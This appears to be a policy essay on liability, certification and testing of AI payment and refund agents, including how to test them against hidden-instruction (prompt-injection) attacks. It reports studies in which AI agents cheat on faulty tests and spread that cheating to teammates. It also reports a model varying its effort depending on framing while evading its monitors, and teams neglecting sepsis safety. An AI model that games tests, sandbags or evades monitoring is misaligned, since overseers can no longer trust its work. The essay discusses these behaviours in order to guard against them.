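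A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would give providers a direct reason to install limits. It would also require a reliable record of the instructions, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper approved.

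The panel also noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. American law lets a credit card holder dispute goods that a shop didn't deliver as agreed, while the rules for debit cards deal mainly with unauthorised or mistaken transfers. A dispute over the same three pairs of shoes could therefore end differently depending on which card the agent used.

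The networks could solve this with a rule like the one for chip cards. If the record showed that an agent had exceeded its instructions, the issuer could recover the payment from the agent's provider, but if the agent had followed them, the shopper would pay. Providers would have to accept the rule when they registered. They might also have to pay a deposit, since many have no card sales from which a bank could deduct the money.

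### Which gatekeepers can exclude an agent

A certificate, an insurance policy or a payment-network rule binds a vendor only if someone can stop the vendor's agent from working, and who can do that depends on what the agent does.

| Agent's action | Who can block it | How a vendor might avoid the block |
|---|---|---|
| Buying with a card issued for agents | The card network or the issuer | Use an ordinary card number and look like a human shopper |
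| Paying from a bank account | The customer's bank | Log in with the customer's password |
| Sending a refund for a retailer | The retailer's payment processor or acquirer | Issue gift cards or store credit instead |
| Reading or sending customer records | The retailer, or the platform that hosts the agent | Sell to less demanding retailers |

Card networks have the most control over which AI agents can make purchases, because when they refuse to register an agent, the refusal applies at every shop that relies on their system. They have less control over an agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page, so they also need shops and card issuers to detect unregistered agents.

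Banks can protect their customers' accounts in a similar way. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are already moving to keep agents out and predicts that the dispute will test consumer protection law. A complete ban would exclude careful vendors along with careless ones and give neither a reason to improve. Admitting only agents that meet a published standard would create a much better incentive.

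The processor that sends the money could block an agent's refunds, but the payment networks' new products are designed for agents that buy. Access to customer records doesn't pass through any similar intermediary. AIUC-1 is broader than the networks' products because it covers data leaks as well as payments, but AIUC can only withhold a certificate, and a vendor without one can still sell to buyers that don't ask for it.

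Insurers have the same limitation, because a vendor they refuse to cover can operate without insurance unless a customer or a law requires it. Weil's proposal to make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers would make insurers their gatekeepers, though most of the pressure would then come from a statute.

A private company could also make AIUC-1 binding by requiring certification. Mastercard could require a certificate before registering an agent, or Salesforce could require one before listing another company's agent on its platform. Either company would face the same conflict of interest that weakened enforcement by acquirers.

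## Whether agent safeguards can be specified and tested

Mastercard or Salesforce could demand a certificate for every agent, but the certificate would help buyers only if an assessor could tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Permissions, spending limits, approval steps, logs and a means of shutdown are part of the software around the language model, so an assessor can inspect them about as easily as they could search a merchant's database for stored PINs. Resisting hostile instructions and staying within the assigned task depend on how the agent behaves. An assessor can't check these by inspecting settings, and has to test the agent on a sample of cases and estimate how often it fails.

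### Controls that an assessor can inspect

A retailer could write its refund limits into the contract like this:

> The payment system will reject any refund to a card other than the one that paid. It will also reject any refund that brings the total refunded on an order above $200, unless an employee's approval is on record. The vendor will not change these rules without the retailer's written consent.

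An assessor would first check where the rules are enforced. If they exist only in the model's instructions, the vendor has broken the contract, because the model might ignore them. The assessor would then bypass the model and send commands to the payment system. The system should refund $199 to the original card but reject a refund of $201, a refund of $50 to a new card, and the second of two $150 refunds on the same order. A few tests are informative because ordinary software applies the same rule every time.

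The assessor could also search the log for refunds that broke the rules, and compare the log with the bank's records to find missing entries. A computer could check every refund, even if the retailer paid 300,000 in a year. If each entry also recorded the rules in force at the time, the search would reveal lapses between audits.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. It intercepts each action after the model has chosen it, compares the action with written rules, and permits or refuses it. It refuses any action that no rule permits, and any action at all if the check itself breaks down. In preliminary measurements, each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so a shopper wouldn't notice the delay. But the team has not yet connected the prototype to the systems that companies use to run agents,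 and a retailer would need its own copy of the records because the prototype's log would not reveal tampering.

Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1 sets objectives, such as "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", without prescribing how software should enforce them. Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate even if one relies on rules in the payment system and the other relies more on the model's judgment. A buyer would need to ask which method the vendor uses.

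The written consent requirement addresses a more gradual problem. According to Joshi and colleagues, financial companies have introduced agents as cautious pilots, then relaxed the confirmation steps and raised the limits little by little. The agents ended up with far more authority than their oversight was meant for, without anyone having decided to give it to them.

Shutdown is also easy to specify. A contract could require the agent to stop within 60 seconds of the retailer's command and cancel any pending payments, and an assessor could time the shutdown. Human approval is harder to test. An assessor can confirm that the software waits for an employee, but not that the employee reads the request. To check that, the retailer would have to mix some bad requests in with the real ones and count how many the employee approves.

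### Behaviour that an assessor can only sample

A clause about hostile instructions has to define a test:

> Before each release, an independent tester will send the agent 2,000 refund requests that contain hidden instructions. The tester will choose the requests at random from a collection the vendor has not seen. The agent fails if it attempts any unauthorised action, even one that the payment system would block.

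The tester would run a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and tools as the one on sale. The tester would also count blocked attempts, because a good payment rule could otherwise hide the fact that the model is easily tricked.

Suppose the agent passes all 2,000 tests. If it fails a share p of such requests, and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

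p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 2,000 tests the bound is about 0.15%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar actions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A retailer that sent its agent ten fake requests a month would have 120 results after a year. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests covered 14 risk categories, or about 417 tests each if the testers divided them evenly. If an agent passed every test in one category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 0.7%.

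A strict pass mark can also reject good agents. An agent that fails only once in 10,000 requests would have an 18% chance of failing this test. The vendor might reasonably ask for a pass mark that allows one failure, but the upper bound on the failure rate for an agent that failed once would be about 0.24%.

Inspectable controls can limit the damage from failures that testing misses. If the model followed 1,500 hidden instructions but the payment system capped each order's refunds at $200, the retailer would lose at most $300,000. But payment rules can't stop the agent from wrongly refusing honest customers. To find those errors, the retailer would have to ask an employee to review a random sample of refused requests and compare the employee's decisions with the agent's.

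Some companies offer to combine both kinds of evidence in one score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index that multiplies four scores together and takes the fourth root. The scores cover the agent's behaviour, the information and instructions it receives, its compliance with rules, and the company's control over it. An agent that scored 95 on three of these and 40 on control would still get about 77 overall. To guard against this, Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the index, adds rules that block release after a critical failure, whatever the overall score. A retailer's contract should include such rules, so that a high score for resisting attacks can't make up for a missing spending limit.

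### When tests stop resembling use

The bound of 0.15% assumes that the 2,000 tests were independent and that real requests resemble them. But a tester might write 50 attacks and make 40 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the bound rises to 5.8%.

Attackers choose their requests and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.15% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The fraudster can then reuse the wording that worked and sell it to others. The agent may fail almost every time on that wording, even though its average failure rate in the test was very low.

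A model update can invalidate earlier test results. If a vendor updates its model every month and spreads 2,000 tests evenly over the year, each version gets about 167 tests. Passing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the version's failure rate is below about 1.8%. New tools cause a similar problem, because tests run before an agent could issue store credit don't show whether it would misuse that ability. A payment system that refuses anything its rules don't permit would block store credit until someone wrote a rule allowing it, but earlier tests of the agent's behaviour offer no such protection.

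An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists a model's awareness of being evaluated among the weaknesses of testing only a finished model. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had put more or less effort into a task depending on how people framed the work, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

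A contract can reduce these problems by requiring testers to repeat their tests after every change to the model, instructions or tools, and to mix test requests with ordinary ones so that the tests are hard to recognise. It can't remove the problems, because tests can't include attacks that criminals haven't invented yet.

### What developers disclose about testing

Buyers can learn little about the safety of most agents from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents.

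Enterprise agents lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. Enterprise developers more often published security certificates such as SOC 2, which do not show how an agent behaves. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent product but gave no methods or results.

Inspectable controls were somewhat better documented. Developers described a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four agents that could act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some enterprise platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Nine agents had no documented guardrails.

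These figures measure disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A vendor may also show a large customer results that it doesn't publish. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so a product that handles only refunds would not have qualified. The index also predates most of the AIUC-1 certificates.

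Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The others had, at most, tests of the underlying model, and Staufer and colleagues warn that reports of these tests may give buyers false assurance. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still misuse a payment tool, so a contract should require test results for the complete agent.

### Why a certificate for one agent may not cover a team

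A vendor might sell a team of agents in which one reads receipts, another applies the returns policy and a third sends the money. Even if each agent passed its own test, they could behave differently when working together.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could honestly fail that test, report it, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

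In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after a single earlier cheat when nobody warned them. Only 12 did so after one warning, and two after a second. But if the cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

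The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Small changes in the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated (30 of 68), compared with 7% in the first experiment. A certificate that doesn't specify the agent's instructions could therefore cover an agent that behaves very differently from the one the assessor tested.

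The experiments all used programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often cheating would start or spread among refund agents. They do suggest that a vendor should remove rejected work from the records its agents share. Replacing the agents may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely than others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

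Teams of agents can also become less safe without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

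The agents could not meet both the safety and cost requirements, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A refund team might similarly have to choose between careful checks and speed.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from a test of the same team on another task.

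Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one, because it lay outside their own assignment. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

The study also tested several remedies on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. Single agents did 24 points better than the ordinary team. The effect of naming a safety lead alone varied across models, and group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The study covered only Claude models, and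 Anthropic's fellowship programme supported it.

A safety lead is useful for a contract because an assessor can check the agent team's settings for one, though its effect on behaviour still needs testing. The contract should also apply spending limits to the whole team, because nine agents with separate daily caps of $10,000 could together pay out $90,000 a day. The certificate should list the team's agents, their roles and the records they share, and the vendor should have the team retested if any of these change.

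### What outside evaluators can see

Developers of the most advanced models have started to let outsiders examine far more than finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

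In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

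OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under agreed limits on access. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and they may publicly explain the limitations of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

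OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Both companies had also made commitments under a White House accord on advanced AI, and neither programme came from a customer's contract.

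The table compares these arrangements with an audit clause that a retailer might realistically obtain from the vendor of a refund agent.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Retailer's audit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Settings, logs and a test copy of the retailer's own agent |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models and practices | Models' behaviour and the company's internal tests | Whether the agent meets the contract |
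| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Whatever the vendor agrees to |

A retailer could not afford the kind of access that Apollo Research has. Six people working for four months, at an assumed $15,000 a month each, would cost $360,000, or fifteen years of fees for an agent that costs $2,000 a month. The vendor also can't grant access to a model developer's offices, because it is only the developer's customer.

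Such access also would not answer most of the retailer's questions. Apollo Research and Transluce are studying whether models deceive people or undermine controls, not whether a particular agent sends refunds to the right card. The retailer can learn more about its agent's refunds from its own logs and a few thousand well-designed tests.

A retailer buying an AI agent could still copy some existing terms on publication into its contract. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so the retailer would have no standard wording to use. But the contract could require every audit report to state what the assessor was not allowed to examine, what the vendor removed, and which conclusions depended on the removed material. If a report showed that the vendor had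 withheld the results of its tests with hidden instructions, the retailer would know to run those tests itself before connecting the agent to its payment system.
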